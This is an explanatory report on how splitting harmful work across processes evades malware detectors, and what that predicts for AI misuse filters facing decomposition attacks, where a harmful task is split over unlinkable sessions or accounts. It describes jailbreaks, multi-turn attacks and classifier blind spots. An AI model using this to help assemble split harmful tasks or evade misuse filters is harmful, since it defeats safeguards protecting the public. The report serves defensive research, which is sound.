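# Splitting a harmful task across sessions or accounts: what malware detection predicts for AI misuse filters

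## What misuse filters and behavioural malware detectors look at

A misuse filter is software that an AI company runs alongside a language model to stop people from getting the model's help with serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Most of these filters judge one request or one conversation at a time. Suppose someone asks for a piece of malicious software and the model refuses. They then ask for several components in separate sessions, each of them something ordinary programmers request every day, and combine the answers on a home computer. The filter scores each acceptable request but not the harmful program assembled from the answers. Research papers usually call this a decomposition attack. A plainer name is task splitting, which means dividing a harmful task into parts that each look acceptable alone.

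Computer security researchers faced the same problem before AI companies did. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Naked Sun* that malware detectors can fail when a malicious program divides its work among cooperating processes. The title comes from an Isaac Asimov novel in which several robots each perform an apparently innocent action, and together the actions amount to a murder. How much the malware results predict about AI misuse filters depends on how similar the two kinds of detector are, starting with what each one scores.

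### How a behavioural detector scores a process

The operating system tracks a running program as a process, with its own memory and its own record of the files it opens. One program can start many processes. Older antivirus tools compared a program's code with signatures of known malware, so malware authors defeated them by generating thousands of variants that differ in code but do the same thing. A behavioural detector instead classifies a program by what it does while running. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, seems easy to detect this way because it must rewrite many files and the data it writes looks unusually random.

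ShieldFS, one of the two academic detectors that De Gaspari and colleagues studied most closely, counts how often a process lists folders and how often it reads, writes or renames files. It also records the share of files of a given type that the process has opened and the average entropy of the data it writes. Entropy measures how random data looks, and encrypted data is close to the maximum. ShieldFS computes these features at up to 28 checkpoints, which are based on the share of all files the process has touched, not on elapsed time. The first comes at 0.1% and the last at 100%. At each checkpoint, several classifiers score shorter and longer stretches of the process's history. ShieldFS marks the process as malicious after three positive checkpoints in a row.

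The other detector, RWGuard, is simpler. Its classifier checks a process's disk operations in a sliding three-second window. If they look suspicious, a second module checks whether files have changed abruptly in type, size or content, and a third checks whether the encryption might be legitimate. RWGuard flags the process as malicious only if all three checks indicate that it is.

No single feature is enough to flag a process as malicious. Backup software reads every file on a disk, and a compression tool writes data that looks random. The detector needs to find a combination of features within one process, so the process is its unit of analysis, meaning the thing it scores as a whole. ShieldFS also has a classifier that adds up activity across the entire machine, but uses it only when the verdict on a single process is ambiguous. A group of processes that each look plainly harmless would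 never trigger that classifier.

### The layers around a deployed model

AI companies use several layers of safeguards against misuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during each interaction, and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. A companion post from Anthropic adds access controls, which limit who can use each model.

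Trained refusals are the cheapest layer and the least dependable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), assumes that current training methods are not robust enough on their own, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), calls this layer brittle. Later review by analysts and software is more expensive but more dependable. It can take longer and compare many sessions, provided that the company has kept the records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all traffic on its two most capable models of that summer. But review comes after the model has answered, and as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall stolen data once it has left.

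The defence therefore depends mostly on the middle layer, which consists largely of per-request filters. These are classifiers that allow or block based only on the current request or conversation. What counts as "the current request or conversation" varies widely, as two recent systems show.

Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this separation, for instance by having the model reply in a private code that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, scores the reply as the model generates it, in the context of the full conversation. In tests with people who tried to break the safeguards, it had 2 serious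 breaches in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, though the counts are small.

Running a second language model over everything takes a lot of compute, so the version Anthropic built for live use works in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the guarded model computes internally as it processes text, scores every exchange. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. During December 2025 Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's plain-language account of the system compares that figure with 0.38% for the original classifiers. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because when Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older two-classifier design, it refused only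 0.073% of production queries. The new system more clearly improves robustness and reduces the compute needed.

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Google's Gemini score only the user's input, not the model's reply. They can cover up to about a million tokens (words or fragments of words), enough for several code repositories in one prompt. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attack requests that the researchers had placed inside very long text. The probe they selected slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt and keeps the highest score, so that the surrounding text does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage. Its error rates on test sets of hacking-related and ordinary prompts were as follows.

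| Test prompts | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% |
| Ordinary prompts of near-maximal length | Wrongly flagged | 1.23% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Wrongly flagged | 6.71% |
| Harmless conversations that resemble a gradual attack | Wrongly flagged | 11.48% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.58% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.03% |
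| Conversations that turn malicious over several turns | Missed | 26.25% |
| Attack requests that a language model had disguised | Missed | 42.46% |

These numbers come from collections that the researchers assembled, so 0.7% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. The subjects also differ. Anthropic's paper deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which normal conversations rarely come near. Hacking shares its vocabulary and much of its code with defensive security work, so a filter for hacking has to separate harmful conversations from many legitimate ones that look similar.

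For all their differences, the two systems stop at the same edge. Neither carries anything over from one conversation to the next.

### Why a provider cannot just lower the threshold

Two numbers describe how well a filter works: recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. A classifier produces a score, and its operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

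Take a service with a million sessions, of which ten are harmful, and a filter with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. The filter catches nine of the ten harmful sessions. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990, which is about 5,000. If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

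and in this case it comes to 0.18%. Somebody who reviewed the alarms by hand would read about 555 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

Perfect recall would raise the number of true alarms from nine to ten and leave the 5,000 false alarms unchanged. The share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. At 0.05%, the figure Anthropic published, false alarms would fall to 500. For half of all alarms to be real, the rate would have to drop to about nine in a million.

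Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even with perfect detection, only 66% of alarms would be genuine at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. A more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers that share to 58%, whereas a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system much more than missed attacks do, because the person on duty stops believing it. No one had tested this on security staff at the time, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills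 suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

AI services often block flagged requests automatically, so a false alarm can stop a user's legitimate request. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when choosing their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

Providers sometimes accept many false positives in limited areas. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably harmless. For biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. Across all subjects, more than 95% of sessions passed without any intervention, according to an early company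 figure that Interconnects quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The filters may therefore have intervened in almost 5% of sessions, or up to 50,000 in a service with a million sessions. Anthropic could accept this partly because blocked users got an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6, whose strongest version blocks roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier models did, and it acknowledged the friction for harmless users.

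### Jailbreaks, long conversations and split tasks

A wide margin is a sensible defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards so that it produces the prohibited content itself. That content has to appear in the conversation in some form, even if disguised, so a classifier that covers more of the conversation, or analyses it better, has a chance of detecting it. Some jailbreaks scatter fragments of a harmful question through an innocent-looking prompt. This resembles task splitting, except that the model has to reassemble the fragments before it can answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the reply begins, which was one of their reasons for scoring the reply and the conversation together.

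Multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous messages and gradually escalate within one conversation. They are harder to catch, as the Gemini probe's 26% miss rate suggests. Still, the whole attack is within a single unit of analysis, so it should become easier to detect as filters get better at processing long conversations.

Task splitting may involve no prohibited content at any point. Pramod and colleagues define it as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although none achieves it alone. The literature uses the term loosely. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, all the requests arrive in one conversation, where a monitor can read them all. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the requests arrive through accounts that the service cannot connect. The attacker then combines the answers outside the service's view,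 a step known as pooling, and no conversation contains the whole task.

A filter with a wide enough safety margin could block the pieces of a split task, but it would also block matched benign requests, which are requests from ordinary users for the same help. A filter that judges each request separately has no basis for treating these users differently from the attacker. Sun and colleagues argue that better classification of the current request cannot remove this ambiguity. In their experiments, they count a defence as usable only if it blocks at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

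The usual measure of an attacker's results is the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks for which the attacker obtains every necessary part, so blocking one part is enough to make an attempt fail. Suppose a task needs four parts, and a filter that cannot tell the attacker from anyone else blocks each part with a probability of 1%, independently. The attacker then gets all four on the first try about 96% of the time. To do better, a service needs information beyond the request itself. A stateful monitor, which remembers earlier requests and uses them to judge new ones, can supply it, but only to the extent that the service has linkage, the ability to tell that several sessions or accounts belong to one actor.

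## Malware experiments: dividing the work among cooperating processes

A detector that scores one process at a time cannot link processes that work for the same attacker. Around 2011, malware researchers began to test how much an attacker gains by dividing the work among several processes.

### The first demonstrations

In *Multiprocess Malware* (2011), Ramilli, Bishop and Sun rewrote a small piece of Windows malware called BullMoose as three separate programs. They submitted both versions to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus scanners on a file. In their results table, 38 of 43 scanners recognised the original and none flagged any of the three parts. Those scanners examine a program's code, so the researchers also ran both versions on a computer with behavioural detection tools installed. They list seven such tools and show the outcome for one, ThreatFire, which blocked the original but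 allowed the three processes to complete the task.

Ramilli and colleagues attributed the failure to what they called spatial locality, the part of a system in which antivirus software looks for a suspicious pattern. The term means much the same as unit of analysis, and in most products of the time that was a single process and its descendants. A scanner could have caught the attack by flagging each part separately, but they expected this to produce many false positives because plenty of harmless programs do the same things. One product did catch the divided version because it watched for a change to a particular system setting and raised an alarm whichever program made the change.

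By 2012 the division could be automated. A prototype tool called AutoShadow turned the source code of ordinary malware into cooperating "shadow processes", and several behaviour-based detectors then in use missed these attacks. Ispoglou and Payer (2016), in *malWASH*, avoided creating new processes. Their system cut a program into small pieces and ran them inside programs that were already open, such as a web browser, where the malicious activity mixed with a much larger amount of normal activity. They showed that eight malware samples still worked when run this way, but their claim that detectors would miss them rested more on argument than on measurement.

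These demonstrations showed that dividing the work can defeat a detector. De Gaspari and colleagues measured how quickly detection falls as the number of parts grows and whether it matters how the work is divided, which the demonstrations had not established.

### How De Gaspari and colleagues tested the detectors

De Gaspari and colleagues chose ransomware because it ought to be the hardest kind of malware to hide from a behavioural detector. They reasoned that if dividing the work among processes can hide ransomware, it can probably hide less conspicuous malware too.

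The researchers used recordings that the developers of ShieldFS had collected. These covered about 1.8 billion disk operations by 2,245 ordinary applications on 11 computers in everyday use, as well as the activity of 383 ransomware samples. The researchers trained their version of ShieldFS on 341 of the samples and the applications from ten of the computers, then tested it on the remaining 42 samples and the eleventh computer. Its average accuracy was 98.6% before the ransomware's work was divided among processes. The original developers had reported 97.7%, so the later failures don't come from a poor reproduction of ShieldFS.

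Most of the results come from simulation. For each of the 42 test samples, the researchers had a complete log of its disk operations. They divided the log into shares, calculated the detector's features for each share as if a separate process had produced it, and recorded how many of these simulated processes the detector flagged. They then built a working prototype, Cerberus, and ran it in a virtual machine holding 33,625 files arranged like those of a real office worker. They did not release the prototype publicly.

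The paper calls its main measure accuracy, which is a little misleading because it is actually recall, measured over individual processes rather than whole attacks. De Gaspari and colleagues explain in a footnote to the conference version that these tests included no ordinary programs, so false positives were impossible.

### Dividing the work evenly

In the simplest version, every process does the same mix of work and an equal share of the total. The table gives ShieldFS's results. The last column is the expected number of flagged processes in an average attack, calculated by multiplying the first two columns.

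| Number of processes | Share that ShieldFS flagged | Flagged processes per attack, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 65.5% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 20.1% | 2 |
| 100 | 16.7% | 17 |
| 170 | about 14% | 24 |
| about 7,500 | about 2.5% | 190 |
| about 11,000 | 0% | 0 |

Splitting the malware's work once lowered the detector's recall by a third, and dividing it among ten processes lowered recall by four-fifths. Going from ten processes to a hundred lowered it by only a further 3.4 percentage points, and all of the processes evaded the detector only when there were about 11,000 of them.

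The evader looks more successful in the percentages than in the last column. If the detector flags 17 of an attack's hundred processes, the attack is hardly hidden. ShieldFS also undoes the file changes of any process it classifies as malicious, so it would have saved some of the victim's files. But these are averages over 42 samples, and the detector may tend to flag nearly all of an attack's processes or nearly none, because the processes in an evenly divided attack behave almost identically. A recall of 20.1% could mean that it flags about two processes in every ten-process attack, or all ten in a fifth of the attacks and none in the rest. In the second case, most victims would get no warning.

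Dividing the work evenly among processes is a poor strategy against ShieldFS, because thousands of new processes that all behave alike are conspicuous. De Gaspari and colleagues suggest that a defender could cluster them and analyse the cluster as if it were a single process.

RWGuard, the simpler detector, began at 99.4%. Its recall held steady at first, dropped quickly to about 10% once the number of processes passed a critical point, and reached zero at around 400 processes.

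### Dividing it by kind, or to match ordinary software

The researchers then gave each process only one kind of work. ShieldFS's recall fell to about 2.5% with four processes, whereas dividing the work evenly took about 7,500 processes to lower it that far. With 20 specialized processes, recall was zero.

In a third version, each process did several kinds of work, but in the amounts and proportions typical of ordinary software. This took 170 processes for each sample. ShieldFS flagged none of the more than 7,000 simulated processes across the 42 samples.

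The next table shows how many processes were needed before a detector flagged nothing. The last column gives the number the working prototype used, which was the same against ShieldFS, RWGuard and the commercial product, Malwarebytes Anti-Ransomware.

| How the work was divided | ShieldFS, simulated | RWGuard, simulated | Prototype, all three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | about 11,000 | about 400 | not tested |
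| By kind | 20 | 64 | 18 |
| To match ordinary software | 170 | 10 | 470 |

In every prototype run the ransomware encrypted all the files on the virtual machine without an alarm.

In the two simulated columns, evading ShieldFS took far more processes than evading RWGuard when the researchers divided the work evenly, but fewer when they divided it by kind. A detector that resists one way of dividing the work can still be easy to evade with another, so no single number of processes measures its robustness.

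The prototype runs also show that the evader needed little knowledge of the detector. For RWGuard and Malwarebytes, the researchers took their profile of ordinary software from the ShieldFS recordings, although RWGuard was trained on a different dataset. They did not know which features Malwarebytes used or what data its developers had trained it on. The test against Malwarebytes, a commercial product, was therefore the closest to a real attack, but it was also the least informative because it produced only a pass or a fail for one product on one virtual machine.

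De Gaspari and colleagues put the performance overhead of their method for dividing the work at close to zero, but they expected the malWASH approach to slow down tasks as demanding as mass encryption.

### Why each process looked harmless

In the ShieldFS recordings, all 383 ransomware samples performed all four of the main kinds of disk activity that the behavioural detector counts, while only about 19% of ordinary processes did. A classifier trained on such data learns to associate ransomware with the combination of all four. If each process performs only one kind of activity, no single process shows that combination, although the computer as a whole still does.

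De Gaspari and colleagues checked this explanation by recombining some of the work. When each process did two kinds of work instead of one, ShieldFS's recall started at 70% to 80% instead of 2.5%, then fell towards zero as the number of processes grew. For RWGuard, they divided the same work between two processes in two ways. Recall was about 95% when the two kinds of activity that mattered most to the classifier were in the same process, and about 4% when they were in different processes. Since the malicious work and the number of processes were the same both times, the difference must come from which kinds of activity were combined in one process.

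A missing feature can't be the whole explanation, though. To match ordinary software, the researchers picked a profile that includes all four kinds of activity, which they considered the worst case for the evader, and ShieldFS still flagged nothing. When the work was divided evenly among 170 processes, it had flagged about 14% of them, and those processes showed the same four kinds of activity. The processes in the two tests differed in how much of each kind they did, and in what proportion.

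From this result, De Gaspari and colleagues drew their most general conclusion, that no classifier can separate a ransomware process from a harmless one if both produce the same feature values. A classifier is a function f that takes a list of feature values, v, and returns a verdict, f(v), so identical values get the same verdict whatever f is. A larger model or more training data can change only which values count as malicious. For processes that match ordinary software perfectly, recall therefore equals the false positive rate on the software they match. If the operator tolerates false alarms on 0.5% of such programs, the detector will flag about 0.5% of the matching ransomware processes, and those alarms will look the same as the false ones. In an attack that uses 170 processes, that is fewer than one alarm on average.

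De Gaspari and colleagues call this weakness feature vulnerability, a term from earlier work on malicious Flash files. They conclude that a more sophisticated classifier may not be enough unless its designers also rethink the features. They are right to say "may", because their processes matched ordinary software only on average and only in the main features, so a better classifier might still find differences in the others. The argument is also weaker when the work is divided by kind. A process that only repeats one kind of operation does not look like ransomware, but it doesn't look much like most ordinary programs either. De Gaspari and colleagues expected that a classifier could learn to recognise such processes, and researchers have since trained some that do.

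### The classifier that never ran

ShieldFS's system-wide classifier might have detected the divided ransomware. Its developers added it because malware can spread its work over several processes. The classifier was good at catching such malware but likely to raise more false alarms, so they used it only for ambiguous cases.

Each ShieldFS classifier is a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on whether a process is malicious. In practice, ShieldFS ran its system-wide classifier only when the trees split evenly. De Gaspari and colleagues report that when their divided ransomware attack succeeded, the per-process classifiers labeled each process harmless with high confidence, so the system-wide classifier never ran.

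The arithmetic of such a design is simple. Let a be the share of malicious processes that the first stage flags, e the share it passes on as ambiguous, and s the share of those that the second stage catches. Overall recall is then

a + e × s.

If the first stage flags nothing and passes nothing on, a and e are both zero, so recall is zero whether the second stage's s is 50% or 99%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how well ShieldFS's system-wide classifier would have done against divided ransomware.

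RWGuard had a version of the same weakness. Abrupt changes in files may be more informative than the behaviour of the process that made them, but RWGuard checks for them only after its behavioural classifier has flagged a process. The classifier flagged none, so neither of the later modules started.

Both designs were reasonable, because running every check all the time would raise more false alarms and take more computing power. Saving the noisy or compute-intensive check for doubtful cases makes sense if the first stage is uncertain about the hard cases. It usually is for a borderline program, but not for work divided among many processes, because the evidence that would create doubt is spread over records that the first stage never compares. When a per-process classifier confidently labels a process harmless, that label is almost no evidence of whether the process belongs to a harmful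 group.

A broader check can catch divided work only if something other than a single part's score can trigger it, such as random sampling, a count taken across the whole machine, or a fixed schedule. If ShieldFS had also run its system-wide classifier on a random 5% of occasions, and the classifier had caught 90% of the malicious activity it examined, each occasion would have carried a 4.5% chance of detection instead of none. An attack that encrypts thousands of files would have created many such occasions. The random checks would also have produced extra false alarms. Designers of two-stage filters for AI services face a similar choice about what triggers the second stage.

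ShieldFS's rule of three positive checkpoints in a row may have similarly discarded evidence. LaPointe (2021), in *Detecting Evasive Multiprocess Ransomware*, rebuilt the detector and tested it against Cerberus. The per-process classifiers missed Cerberus whenever the rule required two or more consecutive positives, which suggests that some checkpoints were positive but never two in a row. Requiring consecutive positives prevents occasional false alarms about ordinary programs, but it also discards the weak evidence left when work is divided among processes.

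### How far the results reach

LaPointe also replicated some of the other findings, which is reassuring, but the replication was not fully independent. It was a master's thesis supervised by a co-author of *The Naked Sun*, and it used that paper's code and the same recordings. LaPointe also found a shortcoming in the ransomware half of those recordings after examining the everyday computer activity that the ShieldFS developers had simulated while the malware ran. This probably matters less for the curves above, which use only the ransomware's own operations, than for any detector that has to distinguish ransomware from everything else on a machine.

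The samples and detectors are also old. The ransomware samples date from December 2015 and belong to five families, two of which account for almost three-quarters of the total. ShieldFS appeared in 2016 and RWGuard in 2018, and the Malwarebytes product was a beta version. None of the percentages predicts how a current security product would perform. The argument about identical features is less dated because it does not depend on which classifier a product uses.

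The tests measured only recall, so they leave out any false alarms the detectors would have raised if their thresholds had been lowered. ShieldFS might have caught more of the evenly divided processes at a lower threshold, but the tests don't show how many ordinary programs it would also have stopped.

D'Elia et al. (2021) doubt that the attack is as stealthy as it looks. They argue that dedicated processes are conspicuous, because security software can analyse each one immediately and try to correlate them, and that even a design that imitates ordinary programs needs at least 18 to 20 processes. In De Gaspari and colleagues' results, those numbers are for dividing the work by kind, while imitation took 170 processes against ShieldFS in simulation and 470 in the live runs. The higher numbers strengthen the objection, except for RWGuard, which ten imitating processes were enough to evade in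 simulation. But the objection applies only if a defender counts or compares processes, and the per-process classifiers in ShieldFS and RWGuard used no features that did so.

There was also little sign at the time that criminals were using the technique. De Gaspari and colleagues reviewed ransomware already in circulation and found families that run several processes, including WannaCry, but in those families one process did all the encrypting and the others handled auxiliary tasks. The experiments showed what an attacker could do, but attackers who were getting past existing defences by simpler means had little reason to use the technique.

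The restriction to ransomware is harder to assess. De Gaspari and colleagues treat it as a strength because ransomware is so distinctive, and believe that in principle the same approach would fool other detectors that analyse one process at a time. But ransomware is also unusually easy to divide. Encrypting 33,625 files is 33,625 small jobs, none of which needs another's result, so an attacker can spread them over almost any number of processes. In many other harmful tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge a narrow case of this problem, in which an operation works only if the same process has already performed another one, but think attackers can often get around it.

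Other experiments suggest that the weakness extends beyond ransomware. BullMoose was a different type of malware. In *“VANILLA” malware*, Botacin, de Geus and Grégio (2019) also evaded antivirus products by distributing a program's functions over several plain-looking processes, which they attributed to the products' inability to correlate data from multiple sources. But BullMoose was a single program in three parts, too small a test to show how recall falls as the number of parts grows. The detailed curves come from ransomware and from two academic detectors.

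## Malware defences that judge more than one process

Malware researchers have responded to these attacks either by training detectors on examples of divided work or by having them judge more than one process at a time. Better training data was enough against one way of dividing the work, but processes that imitate ordinary software were harder to counter.

### Retraining on divided ransomware

In a longer version of their study, published in 2022, De Gaspari and colleagues retrained the ShieldFS detector without changing its design. They added to the training data ransomware that divides its operations among processes by kind. Recall stayed above about 97% even when 200 processes shared the work, whereas the original detector caught nothing once 20 processes shared it.

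A defender can't know in advance how finely an attacker will divide the work, so the researchers also trained a version on examples in which at most ten processes shared each kind of work. It caught everything at up to ten processes per kind, 92% at 25 and about 86% at 50. The original failure against work divided by kind therefore came largely from a gap in the training data. It is unknown how retraining affected false alarms, because the test sets that De Gaspari and colleagues describe contain only ransomware.

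Retraining works here because a process that does only one kind of work is unusual in itself. De Gaspari and colleagues did not try retraining against processes that match ordinary software. If the feature values of those processes are identical to those of ordinary software, more training data cannot help.

Retrained detectors also become less effective over time. In *Detecting Ransomware Despite I/O Overhead*, van Sloun, Woeste and colleagues (2025) used the ShieldFS recordings to train two detectors that score single processes. Each detector caught 12 of 47 newer samples, most of them from 2020 to 2023.

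### Finding the processes that work together

The most direct remedy is to identify the cooperating processes and score them as one program. Ramilli and colleagues suggested in 2011 that antivirus software could correlate every event on a computer, whichever process caused it, but they did not build such a tool. Some intrusion detection systems already worked in a similar way, but the researchers thought the constant checking would slow home computers too much.

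Apart from the problem of speed, a detector that scores a group of processes has to work out which ones belong to it. The easiest clue is which process started which, but cooperating processes don't need a common parent. Messages between processes look more promising, since processes that share a job must coordinate somehow. But De Gaspari and colleagues point out that the processes can keep this communication to a minimum and hide it in covert channels, which are routes that the operating system does not treat as communication. Ordinary programs also exchange messages all the time, so a detector that found a link between two processes would still have to decide whether it was a sign of malware.

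A provenance graph records which processes touched which files, network connections and areas of memory, so a defender can follow information between processes that never contact each other directly. Detectors based on such graphs have exposed intruders who worked slowly and across several machines. De Gaspari and colleagues considered the approach interesting but not ready for ransomware, because existing detectors usually raised an alarm only after several stages of an attack. That is soon enough to expose a spy but too late to save a victim's files. Detectors that learned normal behaviour without labelled examples were also inaccurate on machines with unpredictable workloads, such as office computers.

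Ramilli and colleagues also proposed that antivirus software look for the effects of an attack, which avoids having to work out which processes are cooperating. The one product that caught their divided malware had done this by monitoring Internet Explorer's start page setting. They thought the defender needed to know only that the page had changed, and could investigate why later.

Monitoring one setting protects against one kind of damage. Against ransomware, defenders can apply the same approach more broadly by monitoring the victim's files, because every attack must eventually reach them.

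### Scoring each file

*Minerva* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same five researchers as *The Naked Sun*, describes a detector built on this principle. The detector keeps a record for each of the user's files and adds up what all processes do to that file.

A driver in the core of the operating system logs reads and writes to files in folders such as Documents and Desktop, and ignores system and program files. Minerva divides this log into windows of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds. For every active file and every window, it computes seven features:

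- the average entropy of the data that processes read from the file
- the average entropy of the data they write to it
- the share of the file they read
- the share they write
- the ratio of reading to writing
- the number of operations
- the number of processes taking part

A separate neural network for each window length then classifies the file's activity as malicious or harmless. If any one network classifies the same file's activity as malicious in two consecutive windows, Minerva treats every process that accessed the file in those windows as ransomware and suspends it. When the activity is too brief to fill two windows, Minerva uses whatever activity is available.

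Ordinary programs usually rewrite small parts of a file, and the data they write resembles the data they read. Ransomware replaces most or all of a file with data that looks random. Dividing that job among many processes does not change how much of the file is replaced or how random the new data looks. It also adds a clue, because in nearly every window only one ordinary process works on any given file.

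Hitaj and colleagues tested Minerva on the older ransomware recordings, recent samples they collected, and the divided ransomware from their earlier study. They also built 21 variants designed to evade Minerva.

| File activity | Share of files that Minerva flagged |
|---|---|
| Older ransomware | 99.23% |
| Recent ransomware | 99.70% |
| Ransomware divided among processes | 99.98% |
| Variants that disguised how random the data looked | 99.93% |
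| Variants that encrypted more slowly | 99.94% |
| Variants that used fewer, larger operations | 98.16% |
| Harmless activity | 2.75% |

The percentages are calculated per file, which is a stricter test than calculating them per attack. A detector that noticed each attack only as it reached the last few files would score 100% on a per-attack measure.

Minerva took at most 0.52 seconds to identify over 99% of the ransomware it detected, about as long as two of its shortest windows. Hitaj and colleagues estimate that fast modern ransomware would encrypt 19 files in that time on average, and the fastest families about 130. That would be between 0.06% and 0.4% of the 33,625 files on the virtual machine from *The Naked Sun*.

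The evasive variants did poorly because the features depend on one another. For example, making the written data look less random takes extra writes, which raises the number of operations. Variants that slowed their encryption by up to 80% escaped some of the short windows, but the longer windows caught them, after 1.82 seconds on average.

The 99.98% partly reflects retraining, because Minerva's training data included two of the 21 evasive variants and divided ransomware from the same collection as the test data. But retraining could not have separated processes that match ordinary software from the software they match, so the new unit of analysis probably explains much of the result. Minerva's developers also designed the variants, and an outsider might have found better ones. The developers acknowledge that ransomware might still get through if it coordinated its activity with that of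 harmless programs.

The false positive rate is Minerva's weakest result. Each network alone wrongly flags between 1.1% and 1.7% of harmless files, but any one network can raise an alarm, so the combined rate is higher. Minerva would flag about 275 of every 10,000 harmless files in use, and each alarm suspends every program that touched the file. Hitaj and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm which programs are legitimate, but at that rate the requests would be tiresome.

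### When one document becomes several files

Ransomware can also divide its work among files. Ahmed, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 ransomware families in *DEFEAT* and found that about 44% use more than one file to encrypt each of the victim's files. In one of their examples, the ransomware reads an audio recording, writes an encrypted version under a new name and deletes the original. A detector that keeps a separate record for each file logs a read and a deletion for one file, and a creation and a write for the other. A Windows system process also does some of the reading, which makes the activity look more routine.

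The ransomware detector DEFEAT groups file events around a "user asset", which is a document together with any temporary or renamed copies. It links two files if they share an operating system identifier or if their names match apart from the ending. It also links files in the same folder when the same process is working on both at once. The detector turns each group of events into a graph and compares it with clusters of graphs that analysts have already labelled. On a collection of 97.8 million file events, its accuracy was 99.2%, about seven percentage points higher than that of RWGuard and two other detectors. It can classify the activity as soon as the ransomware has finished encrypting the first file.

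DEFEAT gathers events from different processes into one group, but one of its links and its rule for deciding when a group is complete still depend on which process is active. This dependence could matter against an attack that deliberately spreads the handling of each document over many processes.

### Watching the whole machine

Another approach analyses the activity of all processes together, without choosing an object to protect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ERW-Radar*, noticed that evasive ransomware is repetitive. To look harmless, it has to keep each burst of activity small and ordinary, so it needs many similar bursts to get through a victim's files. ERW-Radar compares the latest file operations from all processes on the machine with a longer history and looks for similar stretches. When the disk is idle, a second component checks whether the byte values in recently changed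 files are spread as evenly as encryption would make them.

In tests with 132 evasive samples, the first component's accuracy was 96.18%. Only seven samples belonged to the category Zhao and colleagues call splitting, and the component's recall on them was 96.31%. Five of the seven came from Conti and Ryuk, families in which one process does all the encrypting and others handle auxiliary tasks, so even seven overstates how many samples split the encryption itself. The other two were research prototypes.

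Ten more samples came from ANIMAGUS, a research prototype that imitates programs such as Microsoft Office and divides its work among processes. Recall on these was 95.23%, compared with 47.58% for a ShieldFS reconstruction that the researchers trained on their own data. This is better evidence that comparing activity across the machine helps against imitation, but ten variants of one prototype are a narrow test.

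Zhao and colleagues also ran ERW-Radar for a week on ten computers in normal use, which few studies of this kind do. The first component raised 173 false alerts, about two and a half per computer per day. Checking the contents of the files reduced these to 17. The first component's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points when ransomware paused for more than 60% of its operations, because too few repetitions remained in the stretch being analysed. The check on file contents doesn't depend on repetition, but it may come later because it normally waits for the disk to be idle.

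Several of the same researchers then tackled a more general problem with machine-wide detection. A computer runs many programs at once, and their combined activity can hide ransomware or make harmless work look malicious. *System-Wide Ransomware Attack Detection via Perturbation-Resilient Representation Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes their detector, CoLPR. They ran realistic combinations of programs and recorded the same combination under different disturbances. They then trained a model to give recordings of the same combination similar internal descriptions, so that it would learn to ignore the disturbance and keep whatever distinguishes an attack.

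CoLPR reached 100% recall and 98.7% accuracy across three environments. Its errors, 1.3% of all cases, were therefore all false alarms, so its false positive rate, which counts only harmless cases, must be higher than 1.3%. Its average delay was 5.31 seconds, ten times Minerva's. At the encryption speeds that Hitaj and colleagues assumed, ransomware would encrypt about 190 files in that time, or about 1,300 for the fastest families. Yuan and colleagues rely on a backup covering the last 60 seconds, from which the victim could recover the files.

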